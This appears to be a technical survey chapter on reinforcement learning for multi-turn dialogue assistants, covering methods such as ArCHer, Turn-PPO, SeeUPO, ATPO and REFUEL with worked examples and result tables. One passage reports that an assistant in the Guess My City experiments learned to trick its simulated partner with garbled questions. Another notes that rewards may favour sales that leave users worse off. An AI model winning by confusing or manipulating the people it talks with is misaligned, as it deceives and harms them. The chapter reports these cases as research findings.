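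A planner trained with one conversation partner doesn't always do worse with another. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small planner to steer the language model Llama 2 in simulated negotiations and other social scenarios. Its partner in training was an unsteered copy of the same model. Steering raised the average score, as judged by GPT-4, from 3.24 to 3.59 with that partner and from 3.25 to 3.73 with the newer Llama 3, which was not used in training. However, both partners were fixed programs, so neither could learn how the steered model behaved.

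If experience only changes the mix of users, developers can treat it as part of $z$. They can record the number of earlier calls in the state, or collect training conversations from the right mix of people. Accounting for experience is harder when users respond to the policy itself.

Suppose, as before, that 10 per cent of users leave when asked which Portland they mean, so the assistant should ask unless it is at least 81 per cent sure. Training teaches it to ask. Regular users notice, and two-thirds of the Maine travellers start writing "Portland, Maine" to avoid the question. The bare word "Portland" now comes from the 70 per cent of users who want Oregon and the 10 per cent who want Maine but don't specify it. It therefore means Oregon with probability $0.7/0.8$, or 0.875, so the assistant should now book without asking. Its training data is out of date because its own questions changed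 how users write.

If users change in response to the policy, the user transition needs the policy as a subscript, $U_\pi$. Developers then have to deploy a policy, observe how users respond, retrain and repeat. This process may settle on a policy that is optimal for the user behavior it produces, but it can also keep cycling. The ordinary equation for Q-values can't guarantee a good outcome because it holds $U$ fixed while the policy improves.

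### Users who bargain

Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, argue that Markov decision processes, including partially observable ones, suit only dialogues in which the user's behaviour is stable and both sides work towards the user's goal. This is stricter than the mathematics requires. A chess program with a fixed strategy is an opponent, but it can still be treated as an environment because its next move has a fixed distribution given the game so far. So can a buyer who responds to a high price with a very low offer, since the price is in the history. The problem arises when she bargains differently because she has learned about the seller's policy outside the dialogue.

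Suppose an assistant is selling a car that is worth \$6,000 to the seller and \$10,000 to the buyer. It asks for \$9,000. If the buyer refuses, the assistant can either lower the price to \$7,000, which she accepts, or end the negotiation. The table gives each side's gain.

| Assistant's policy | Buyer accepts the first price | Buyer refuses the first price |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the price after a refusal | Seller \$3,000, buyer \$1,000 | Seller \$1,000, buyer \$3,000 |
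| Stand firm after a refusal | Seller \$3,000, buyer \$1,000 | Both \$0 |

Against buyers with fixed habits, lowering the price is never worse than standing firm, and it is better whenever somebody refuses. Training on recorded negotiations therefore teaches the assistant to give way. Once buyers learn this, they all refuse the first price and the seller earns \$1,000 per car. An assistant known to stand firm would earn \$3,000, because refusing would gain buyers nothing. This advantage doesn't appear in a calculation that holds $U$ fixed, where standing firm after a refusal looks \$1,000 worse than giving way.

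Barlier and colleagues instead use a *stochastic game*, which extends a Markov decision process to several players. Each player has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on everyone's actions. A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy does better against the other players' strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is just an optimal policy.

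A discounted stochastic game always has a Nash equilibrium, but it may have several. The car negotiation has two, one in which the assistant gives way and buyers refuse, and one in which it stands firm and buyers accept. The theory doesn't determine which will occur. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is unique, and an algorithm can learn a strategy from recorded interactions. The experiments by Barlier and colleagues, all in simulation, cover only zero-sum games, but selling a car is not zero-sum, since both sides lose if the deal fails.

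A strategy designed for the best possible opponent may also be too cautious with ordinary people, some of whom accept the first price. Li and colleagues describe dialogue as a two-player game in which each speaker can have a separate reward, but they hold one speaker fixed during training, which makes the game an ordinary decision process for the other speaker.

Most people who use an assistant want it to succeed. If the two players receive the same reward, the game is *purely cooperative*. An *assistance game* is a cooperative game in which only the user knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn it from her words and actions. If her strategy is fixed, this is the hidden-intention problem again. In the full game, she can also choose her messages based on how she expects the assistant to interpret them.

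In the flight example, every Maine traveller could write "Portland, Maine" while the assistant takes "Portland" alone to mean Portland, Oregon. Every first booking would then be right and earn 1, compared with 0.81 for the best policy when nobody adapts. The reverse convention, in which only Oregon travellers name the state, would earn the same. So even when the user and the assistant share a goal, they have to settle on one convention, and a newcomer who doesn't know it may get the wrong flight.

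The shared reward is the most questionable part of this model. Developers choose what to reward the assistant for in training, and a company that earns money from bookings may reward sales that leave the user worse off. The standard form of the game also takes the user's goal as given, which leaves out preferences that the assistant changes.

### Users who come back

Treating a conversation as a closed episode means assuming that earlier conversations don't affect the distribution $\rho$ of its opening message, and that nothing after the last turn counts toward the return. A user who remembers the previous conversation violates both assumptions.

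In the flight example, asking and booking at once are equally good in a single conversation when $2/9$ of users leave on being asked, since each is worth 0.7. Now suppose that half of the users who got the wrong city never come back, and everyone else returns for one more flight, also worth 0.7. Booking at once leads to a wrong booking 30 per cent of the time, so 85 per cent return and the total is $0.7 + 0.85 \times 0.7 = 1.295$. Asking leads to no wrong bookings, so everyone returns and the total is 1.4, which makes asking better over two conversations.

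The NJFun calculation treated every call as independent, although each caller made up to six. One of NJFun's greetings told callers to name an activity or ask for a list of those the system recognized. If this taught callers what to say on their next call, the calculation gave the greeting no credit for later successes.

The formal alternative is to treat all of one user's conversations as a single process. If $G_j$ is the return from conversation $j$, the quantity to maximise is

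$$G_1 + \delta G_2 + \delta^2 G_3 + \dots$$

where $\delta$ sets the weight of later conversations. At $\delta = 0$, only the current conversation counts, as in the closed episode. The state now includes all the earlier conversations. If the assistant has no access to them, the user's memory becomes another hidden variable, and the assistant has to infer it from the current conversation.

Treating all of a person's dialogues as one trajectory leaves fewer trajectories to learn from. NJFun's 311 dialogues would become at most 54 trajectories, one for each caller. Collection is also slow, because a trajectory covering a year of someone's use of an assistant takes a year to record.

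## What counts as one action: tokens, turns and two-level methods

When the user is the environment, a training program must still divide the assistant's side of the conversation into actions. It can treat each token or each complete message as one action. Both choices fit the same transcripts and can rank policies identically, but learning is harder with one than with the other, for reasons that depend on the method.

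### Many small steps or a few enormous ones

Suppose an assistant sends 20 messages of 64 tokens each. In the token-level process, the conversation has 1,280 actions, each a choice among perhaps 50,000 tokens. In the turn-level process, it has 20 actions, each a choice among about $10^{300}$ possible messages.

A long horizon slows down *temporal-difference* methods, which update the estimated value of one step using the observed reward and their own estimate for the next step. In the simplest version, each update carries the effect of a reward at the end of the conversation back by one step. The effect takes 1,280 updates to reach the first token if each token is an action, but only 20 to reach the first message if each message is an action. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that a token-level method called ILQL took more than 10 days to converge on one of its tasks,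 whereas imitating the most successful conversations took less than a day.

Methods that search for the best action are hard to apply when each action is a whole message. Classical Q-learning values the next state by its best action, which here would mean comparing $10^{300}$ messages. CHAI, an earlier turn-level method, samples a few candidates from a fixed language model and sends the one with the highest estimated Q-value. Zhou and colleagues found that CHAI was about four times slower than their own method, even with only five candidates per turn. CHAI improved quickly at first but often levelled off at a lower score. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because it can only choose among messages the fixed model already tends to write.

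### Equal values at two scales

A discount factor of 0.95 mildly favours early rewards when applied per message, but applied per token it would shrink a reward one 64-token message away to less than 4 per cent of its value. To match the token-level and message-level processes, Zhou and colleagues pad every message to the same length $L$ and discount by $\gamma^{1/L}$ per token, so that the discount over a full message is $(\gamma^{1/L})^L = \gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor per token is about 0.9992.

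Suppose the reward $r_k$ arrives with the last token of the $k$-th message, which comes $kL - 1$ steps after the first token of the conversation. The token-level return is then

$$\sum_{k} \big(\gamma^{1/L}\big)^{kL-1}\, r_k = \gamma^{(L-1)/L} \sum_{k} \gamma^{k-1}\, r_k$$

The sum on the right is the turn-level return. The factor in front of it, about 0.951 in this example, is the same for every policy, so the same policies are best in both processes. Without the padding, discounting would again favour short messages.

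Token-level and turn-level learning still differ because an error in the value of one step carries into the estimate for the step before it. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and messages of $L = 64$ tokens, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ turns, or $1/(1-\gamma^{1/L}) \approx 1{,}250$ tokens. Errors can therefore accumulate over roughly 60 times as many steps at the token level. However, each message also supplies 64 token-level training examples instead of one. Since statistical error typically falls with the square root of the number of examples, this reduces the error by a factor of about 8.

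Zhou and colleagues prove a similar bound for a *critic*, the learned network that estimates values. The worst-case average squared error in the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one. With the numbers above, this factor is 7.6, or about 2.8 for the error itself, after taking the square root. The theorem compares two upper limits, so it doesn't show that token-level estimates are worse on any particular task. It also assumes that the critic can represent every value function that arises during training, which is easier at the turn level because the critic doesn't have to value half-written messages.

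### Masking the words of users and tools

A transcript contains tokens that the model didn't write. Token-level training removes them from the loss with a *mask* $m_j$, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for everyone else's:

$$-\sum_j m_j\, A_j \log \pi(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

Here $w_j$ runs over all the tokens in the transcript, and $A_j$ is the estimated advantage. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes masking as the straightforward way to extend single-turn code to several turns.

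The user's words are part of the transition, so they contribute nothing to the policy gradient. However, a language model can compute a probability for any text, so a program that doesn't mask the user's tokens would run without errors and add incorrect terms to the gradient.

Suppose the assistant asks which Portland the user means, the user answers "Maine", and the booking succeeds. An unmasked update would make the model more likely to write "Maine" after its own question, even if the next traveller wants Oregon. After an unsuccessful conversation, it would make the user's words less likely. These extra terms don't average to zero, because the average gradient of a log-probability is zero only for tokens sampled from the model. They can also outnumber the terms for the model's own tokens. If a 100-token query returns a 900-token web page, the page accounts for 90% of the terms in the unmasked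 loss.

Masking removes the user's words as training targets but leaves them in the context, so they still affect the probabilities of the model's later tokens. A helpful reply from the user can also raise the advantage of the model message that prompted it.

### A critic for turns and a policy for tokens

ArCHer, a two-level method by Zhou and colleagues, runs a separate token-level process inside each turn of a turn-level process. The token-level process ends when the message is complete, and its only reward is the turn-level estimate of how good that message was. Unlike a token-level process that spans the whole conversation, it never continues across a user's reply.

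Training starts by collecting conversations. The program stores each turn as a record $(s, y, r, s')$ of the history, the assistant's message, the reward and the next history, alongside records from earlier versions of the policy. Call this store $\mathcal{D}$. A critic with parameters $\theta$ then learns Q-values by minimising

$$J_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,y) - r - \gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

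This is the temporal-difference step. The target is the reward plus the estimated value of the history that followed. A second critic, with parameters $\psi$, learns that value by averaging the Q-values of messages the current policy would send:

$$J_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\big(V_\psi(s) - Q_{\bar\theta}(s,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the targets from changing too quickly. Neither loss takes a maximum over messages, so the size of the action space causes less trouble than in Q-learning.

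Finally, the program takes a stored history, lets the current model write a new message for it and adjusts the token probabilities to increase

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L} A(s,y)\, \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big]$$

where $A(s,y) = Q_\theta(s,y) - V_\psi(s)$ is treated as a fixed number. This is the same kind of update as in single-turn training, with the multi-turn advantage in place of the reward model's score. The critic scores the new message, so no user has to reply to it, and one conversation can support many policy updates.

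Old conversations stay useful, however often the current policy would send the same messages, because each record shows how a user with a given history responded to a given message. The policy's later behaviour enters only through $V(s')$, which the program keeps re-estimating. This reuse assumes that the user transition stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also tried training the critic on the total rewards of finished conversations. This version sometimes learned faster at the start but failed to improve reliably, since those totals reflect the later messages of outdated policies.

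Every token in a message receives the same advantage in this basic version. An optional network predicts the message's advantage from its first few tokens, and the program subtracts this prediction from the actual advantage. If the opening words have already made the message good, the remaining tokens then get little credit. This helped considerably in Guess My City, a game where the assistant's questions are longer and more varied.

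### What the ArCHer experiments found

In Twenty Questions, the assistant must identify one of 157 household items by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, which a small language model answers. The assistant loses one point for every question except the correct guess, so the return lies between $-20$ and 0. ArCHer reached a return of about $-17$ with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 to get just above $-17$. PPO discards its conversations after each round of updates, and on this task it improved steadily only with at least 1,024 new conversations per update.

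A return of $-17$ is still poor play, since a player who could halve the list with each question would need only seven or eight questions. The hundredfold difference therefore measures how quickly the two methods start to improve, although ArCHer later reached higher scores.

The gains were smaller when the method learned only from recorded games. The best version, which favours high-advantage messages that appear in the data, scored $-14.1$, compared with $-15.4$ for imitating the most successful games. The policy update described above fell to $-20$. With no new games to correct it, the policy drifted towards questions that were missing from the recordings, where the critic's estimates were unreliable.

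Most of these experiments used a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about 100 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B, which is about 70 times larger, but only on a version of Twenty Questions with ten possible words, where it learned faster than GPT-2. The method still needs thousands of conversations, and they leave open how to make it work with live users when only about 100 interactions are available.

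In Guess My City, the assistant also learned to trick the language model on the other side into revealing the city's name, and the researchers had to replace such answers with a fixed refusal. In one transcript from the end of training, the simulated player denies being from London but agrees that it is from London when the assistant repeats the question in garbled form. A turn-level critic learns which messages lead to reward, so it can assign a high Q-value to a message that works by confusing the other party.

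### Credit when a reply comes in between

PPO already uses a critic, but most multi-turn versions estimate a value at every token. Li and colleagues argue that these estimates become noisy where the program inserts text from a user or tool. Each step within a message adds one token to the state, while the step at the end adds a whole block of inserted text. They argue that a critic trained on both kinds of step tends to average the two, which makes the advantages less accurate.

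The value of a history is well defined both before and after the user responds. In the flight example with 10 per cent of users leaving when asked, a history that ends with the assistant's question is worth 0.81. The value then rises to 0.9 if the user names a city and falls to 0 if she leaves. A perfect token-level critic would estimate all these values correctly, so the difficulty is learning them from limited data.

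The choice of action also affects how PPO balances its critic against observed results. It calculates advantages as

$$A_n = \delta_n + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{n+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{n+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_n = r_n + \gamma V(s_{n+1}) - V(s_n)$$

where $\delta_n$ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic expected, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later surprises. At $\lambda = 1$, all later luck counts in full. A lower value reduces that noise but relies more on the critic. With $\gamma$ near 1, setting $\lambda = 0.9$ per turn gives a surprise on the next turn 90 per cent of its weight. Applied per token, it would give a surprise 64 tokens later about 0.1 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore say that token-level PPO has to keep both settings at 1, whereas their turn-level version worked best with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$.

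Turn-PPO estimates a value only at the end of each user or tool message and gives the assistant's whole response one advantage. It also applies PPO's limit on probability changes to the whole response rather than to each token. If each of 64 tokens becomes 1 per cent more probable, the response becomes 1.89 times as probable, well past the usual limit of 1.2, which no single token approaches. The limit therefore takes effect much more often than in token-level PPO, and the researchers credit this with smoother training.

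They compared the methods on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The numbers are average rewards:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
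| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The gains over token-level PPO are small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban. But a move in Sokoban always has the same effect, so the larger gains can't come from better handling of unpredictable replies. They fit the explanation about blocks of inserted text, since Sokoban has those blocks too. Neither task involves a conversation with a person.

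GRPO collapsed in three of the five settings. Li and colleagues tried dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the reference penalty and using more varied tasks in each batch, but none of these prevented it. They blame noisy advantages and assigning the same advantage to every turn of a conversation, which together over-train the easier turns.

The flight example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half the time the assistant asks which Portland the user means, and half the time it books the Oregon flight immediately. The opening is then worth the average of 0.81 and 0.70, or 0.755. The table gives the credit for each message, assuming accurate critics and a large group, and omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

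| How the program assigns credit | Question, if the user answers | Question, if the user leaves | Booking the city the user named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation's score minus the group average (GRPO) | $+0.145$ | $-0.755$ | $+0.145$ |
| Turn-level critic, using the actual reply (Turn-PPO) | $+0.145$ | $-0.755$ | 0 |
| Turn-level critic, averaging over replies (ArCHer) | $+0.055$ | $+0.055$ | 0 |

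The question's average credit is 0.055 in all three rows, because nine in ten users answer. Turn-PPO uses the user's next message as evidence about the question, so its credit depends on which user happened to reply. ArCHer averages over many replies before it updates the policy, which removes this randomness but leaves the result dependent on the critic. GRPO also rewards the routine booking that follows, although any assistant with the answer would have made the same booking.

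### Updating the last turn first

The unearned 0.145 in the last column is the value of the history just before the booking (0.9) minus the value of the opening (0.755). Hu and colleagues show that such errors average out in a plain policy gradient without discounting, but not when the algorithm limits probability changes, as PPO and GRPO do. They conclude that GRPO has no general guarantee of improving the policy at each update, but PPO does if its critic is perfect.

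Their own method, SeeUPO, which updates the last turn first, does without a critic. It treats each turn as a separate decision-maker and gives all of them the same score, the conversation's reward minus the average for its group. After updating turn $k$, the program adjusts the weight $M$ of each recorded conversation:

$$M^{k} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid s_k)}\; M^{k+1}$$

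If the update has made the recorded message at turn $k$ twice as probable, the conversation counts twice as much when the program updates turn $k-1$. This weighting accounts for the improved later turns without requiring new conversations.

Hu and colleagues prove that this reverse order converges to the best possible policy, but the proof's conditions exclude most dialogue. It assumes that there are no state transitions and that each turn's policy depends only on the opening and the assistant's own earlier messages. This fits a tool whose output those messages determine, but not a user whose reply is uncertain. Backward calculation can handle uncertain replies, as in the flight example, but the proof would have to average over them. The proof also assumes accurate advantages, and the underlying theory calls for a separate policy for each turn. In practice, all the turns share one network,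 so updating the first turn also changes the last. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that a large network can behave differently enough from turn to turn.

The experiments used two sets of multi-step tool tasks, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. With the Qwen3-14B model, SeeUPO averaged 60.8 per cent, compared with 42.4 for GRPO and 39.4 for PPO. SeeUPO's training steps took about 1.5 times as long as those of either other method, but it needed half as many processors as PPO.

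The order of updates mattered. Updating from first to last lowered the average to 55.2 per cent, and a random order lowered it to 42.3. The guarantee explains less of the result. A version that kept the raw advantages, and so satisfied this part of the theory, scored only 47.1 per cent. Another version divided the advantages by each group's standard deviation, which breaks the guarantee, and scored 60.3, almost the same as the standard method.

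### Trying several messages from the same point

*ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-level process to medical conversations, where an assistant has to decide what to ask before it answers a multiple-choice question about a case. A language model plays the patient and answers from a list of facts. *ATPO* also trains a turn-level critic, but tries to improve the critic's estimates by exploring several continuations of the same conversation.

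At a history $s$, the assistant writes $N$ candidate messages. The program obtains a reply to each question and estimates the candidate's Q-value from the reward and the critic's value for the next history:

$$\hat{Q}(s, y^i) = r(s, y^i) + \gamma V(s'^{\,i})$$

It then calculates two signs of uncertainty and combines them:

$$U_1 = \Big|\,V(s) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \hat{Q}(s,y^i)\Big|, \qquad U_2 = \operatorname{Var}_i\big[\hat{Q}(s,y^i)\big], \qquad U = \alpha U_1 + (1-\alpha) U_2$$

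Suppose the critic's value for a history is 0.6 and the estimates for four candidates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimates average 0.5, so $U_1$ is 0.1, and their variance $U_2$ is 0.16 before the program rescales it against earlier samples. If $U$ exceeds a set threshold, the program continues all the branches. Otherwise it usually continues one at random, but with a small probability, such as 10 per cent, it keeps them all for variety. Once the tree of conversations reaches its maximum width, the program finishes each branch without splitting it further.

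$U_1$ seems better described as a sign of error in the critic than as a sign of randomness in the patient's replies, which is how Cao and colleagues interpret it. A critic that had learned the correct average would have a small $U_1$ even if individual replies varied widely. $U_1$ is still useful here, because it makes sense to collect more data for histories whose value the critic estimates poorly.

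The program works backwards through the finished tree, averaging the results of the branches at each history, and trains the critic to predict these averages. For the policy, it calculates each message's advantage from the critic's values, as $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and gives that advantage to every token in the message. Using the tree's averages instead would always give an advantage of zero where only one branch remains, because the average there equals that branch's result.

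The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of medical exam questions converted into dialogues. They report that the method beat other reinforcement learning methods at every size, and that the largest model exceeded the accuracy of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, by 0.92 per cent.

The branching depends on a simulated patient, because a program can return a simulation to an earlier point and try a different question, but a real patient will remember the first one. ArCHer can learn from conversations that each happened only once. The simulated patient also answers any question covered by its facts, no matter how many came before, and never leaves as some users did in the flight example.

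## What single-turn training leaves out

The simplest way to train an assistant for conversation without fitting a critic for each turn is single-turn training on the final response of each recorded conversation. Rafailov and colleagues trained this way on Anthropic's multi-turn dialogues when they tested direct preference optimization. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works well with existing software but blame it for many models' poor planning in long conversations.

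Single-turn training causes *covariate shift* because another model wrote the assistant's side of the recorded histories, so the model is trained on conversations it wouldn't have produced itself. The objective is also myopic, because it ignores each message's effect on later turns.

Both errors show up in a standard identity that Gao and colleagues use in their proofs. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the difference between the expected scores of their conversations is

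$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim d_k^{\pi'},\; y_k \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s_k, y_k)\big]$$

where $d_k^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of histories that $\pi'$ produces by turn $k$. Judging whether $\pi'$ is an improvement therefore takes histories from $\pi'$ itself, and advantages that count everything after each message. Single-turn training uses recorded histories and immediate scores instead.

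Suppose an assistant answers a series of linked maths questions. It makes a mistake on 10 per cent of turns if the history is correct, but on 80 per cent if the history already contains a mistake, because the recorded conversations it was trained on include few examples of recovery. When it is tested on correct recorded histories, its error rate on turn 5 is 10 per cent. In its own conversations, only $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, of histories are still correct before turn 5, so its error rate on that turn is $0.66 \times 0.1 + 0.34 \times 0.8$, or about 34 per cent.

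Training on the assistant's own histories would address this problem, but the objective would still count only the reward from the current turn. In the Portland example, a clarifying question doesn't book anything on the turn it is asked, so an assistant trained on this objective would book immediately, no matter how patient its users were.

### Two endings to the same conversation

Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL, their method of regressing on differences between final rewards, to correct both errors. Each round of training collects pairs of conversations as follows:

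1. The current model talks to a simulated user for $K$ turns, where the program draws $K$ at random from 1 to 5.
2. The program picks one of those turns at random and returns to the history $s$ at that point.
3. The model writes a second message $y'$ in place of its original message $y$, and the conversation continues to turn $K$ again.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations, giving $u(\tau)$ and $u(\tau')$.

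The update starts from the penalised objective of ordinary preference training, but uses the Q-value as the reward and the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. The solution has the familiar form

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,y)}}{Z(s)}$$

where $1/\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$ and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

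$$Q(s,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right)$$

Calculating $Z(s)$ is infeasible, but it is the same for $y$ and $y'$, so it cancels when we subtract one Q-value from the other. The Q-values themselves are also unknown, but the current policy wrote the rest of each conversation, so the final scores are unbiased samples of them. REFUEL therefore chooses the policy $\pi$ that minimises the average of

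$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) - \big(u(\tau) - u(\tau')\big)\right]^2$$

Unlike ArCHer, REFUEL doesn't need a critic, because the policy's log-probabilities represent the difference between two Q-values. It also doesn't need to estimate the value of the history, which is the same for both conversations and cancels out of that difference.

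The researchers set $\eta$ to 100 in the first round and 10 in the second. If one message leads to final scores that are 0.02 higher on average than another's, the first round should multiply the odds of choosing it over the other by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The second round would multiply them by only about 1.2.

Gao and colleagues prove that, if the regression is accurate enough, REFUEL eventually does about as well as any policy that its training conversations cover. A policy is covered if the policies used in training have a reasonable chance of producing any history or message that it would produce. The guarantee does not apply to strategies the model never tries. If the model never asks clarifying questions, for example, it cannot learn from pairs of conversations how much such questions help.

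### Correcting one error at a time

The experiments come close to a *factorial* design, which tests each correction alone and both together. REFUEL extends the loss of the single-turn algorithm REBEL, so versions of REBEL can serve as comparisons. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on reasoning questions from the UltraInteract dataset, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. On 500 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained models' dialogues with those of Llama-3-8B before this training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won, averaged over five turns.

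| Source of the histories | Scored at the current turn | Scored at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | 51.52 | 54.18 |
| The model's own conversations | 54.24 | 56.64 |

Using the model's own histories instead of recorded ones adds 2.7 points with a myopic score and 2.5 with a long-term score taken at the end. Using the long-term score instead of the myopic one adds 2.7 points with recorded histories and 2.4 with the model's own. The two gains nearly add up, as one would expect if the errors were largely separate. The bottom-right figure is for REFUEL after two rounds, but REFUEL had already reached 56.32 after one.

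The averages conceal a change over the conversation:

| Version | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Own histories only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Long-term score only | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Both (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

Single-turn REBEL does best on the first turn, where covariate shift can't arise because there are no earlier assistant replies. By turn 4, it does worse than the untrained model.

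These numbers have considerable sampling error. A win rate near 55 per cent on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference between two independent win rates is about 3.1 points. Averaging over turns reduces this, but because the turns of a conversation are correlated, the standard error of a difference between two averages could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The gains of 2.4 to 2.7 points are therefore each less than two standard errors, too small to establish the benefit of either correction on its own. The 4.8-point deficit at turn 1 is also uncertain. REFUEL's 10.2-point lead over single-turn REBEL at turn 5 is more than three standard errors. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

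The versions also differ in the mix of dialogue lengths they train on. About 54 per cent of the recorded training dialogues have only one turn, and 10 per cent reach a fourth. For dialogues the model produced itself, the figures are 20 and 40 per cent. The apparent benefit of using the model's own histories may therefore come partly from more training on long conversations, and single-turn REBEL's lead at turn 1 may come partly from more training on opening messages. The two versions in each row have almost the same mix of lengths, so the effect of scoring at the end is easier to interpret.

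Each correction also helped two other algorithms. For direct preference optimization, the average win rate rose from 51.6 to 53.7 with the model's own histories and to 52.7 with a long-term score. For RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method, it rose from 44.3 to 48.0 with the model's own histories and to 50.2 with a long-term score. These results add some support, but the tests of all three algorithms share a simulated user, a judge and the same imbalance in conversation lengths.

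Gao and colleagues report that a model trained with REFUEL beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in long dialogues. At turn 5, it won 58.6 per cent of comparisons against the original model, before REFUEL training, while the larger model won 55.4 per cent, a difference of only about one standard error. The win rates also measure GPT-4's preferences rather than correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the REFUEL-trained model avoids repeating earlier calculations but converts 7 m 77 cm into 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

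### Questions written in advance

In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing dialogues, so the assistant couldn't improve its score by influencing the questions. GPT-4 judged each dialogue as a whole. The table again shows win rates against the untrained model on 500 test dialogues.

| Dataset | Neither correction | Own histories only | Long-term score only | Both (REFUEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
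| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | 79.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| UltraInteract | 70.4 | 73.4 | 34.4 | 79.6 |

When the model trains on its own histories, scoring at the end adds 6.2 points on UltraInteract, a little over two standard errors, and 2.6 points on Anthropic's dialogues, about one standard error. On UltraInteract, an early answer can help a later one by leaving a correct intermediate result to build on, so at least part of the benefit of long-term training doesn't depend on steering the user.

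On UltraInteract, however, the gains are no longer additive. Scoring at the end with recorded histories cuts the win rate by more than half, to well below that of the untrained model. RLOO falls to 33.3 per cent in the same condition, so the problem isn't specific to REBEL's loss. Correcting myopia without correcting covariate shift can evidently do harm.

### Long-term value as a single-turn reward

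Single-turn methods might still be sufficient if the reward for each message included its later effects. *Iterative Policy Optimization* supports this with a theorem. Suppose that for every conversation history, the new policy's messages have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's, where the Q-values assume that the old policy writes the rest of the conversation. Then the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations.

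The result follows from the identity above because the condition makes the average advantage at every history at least zero, so no term in the sum can be negative. An optimiser can therefore work on one message at a time, provided its reward is the Q-value.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* applies this to companies that deploy a model for days or weeks, log its conversations, retrain it and deploy it again. After each deployment, a network learns to predict the eventual return from the conversation history and the assistant's next message. This is ordinary reward-model training with returns in place of human ratings. Standard GRPO then improves single responses to the logged histories, using the network's predictions as rewards, so no user or simulator has to reply during training.

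The researchers tested the method in six simulated negotiations, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on both sides. They collected 400 conversations in each of four rounds. For comparison, they ran a myopic version of GRPO, with $\gamma = 0$. The table gives discounted returns on new negotiation scenarios, with a separate scale for each task.

| Negotiation | Before training | Myopic GRPO | GRPO with Q-values |
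|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at a single price | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with two stakeholders | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

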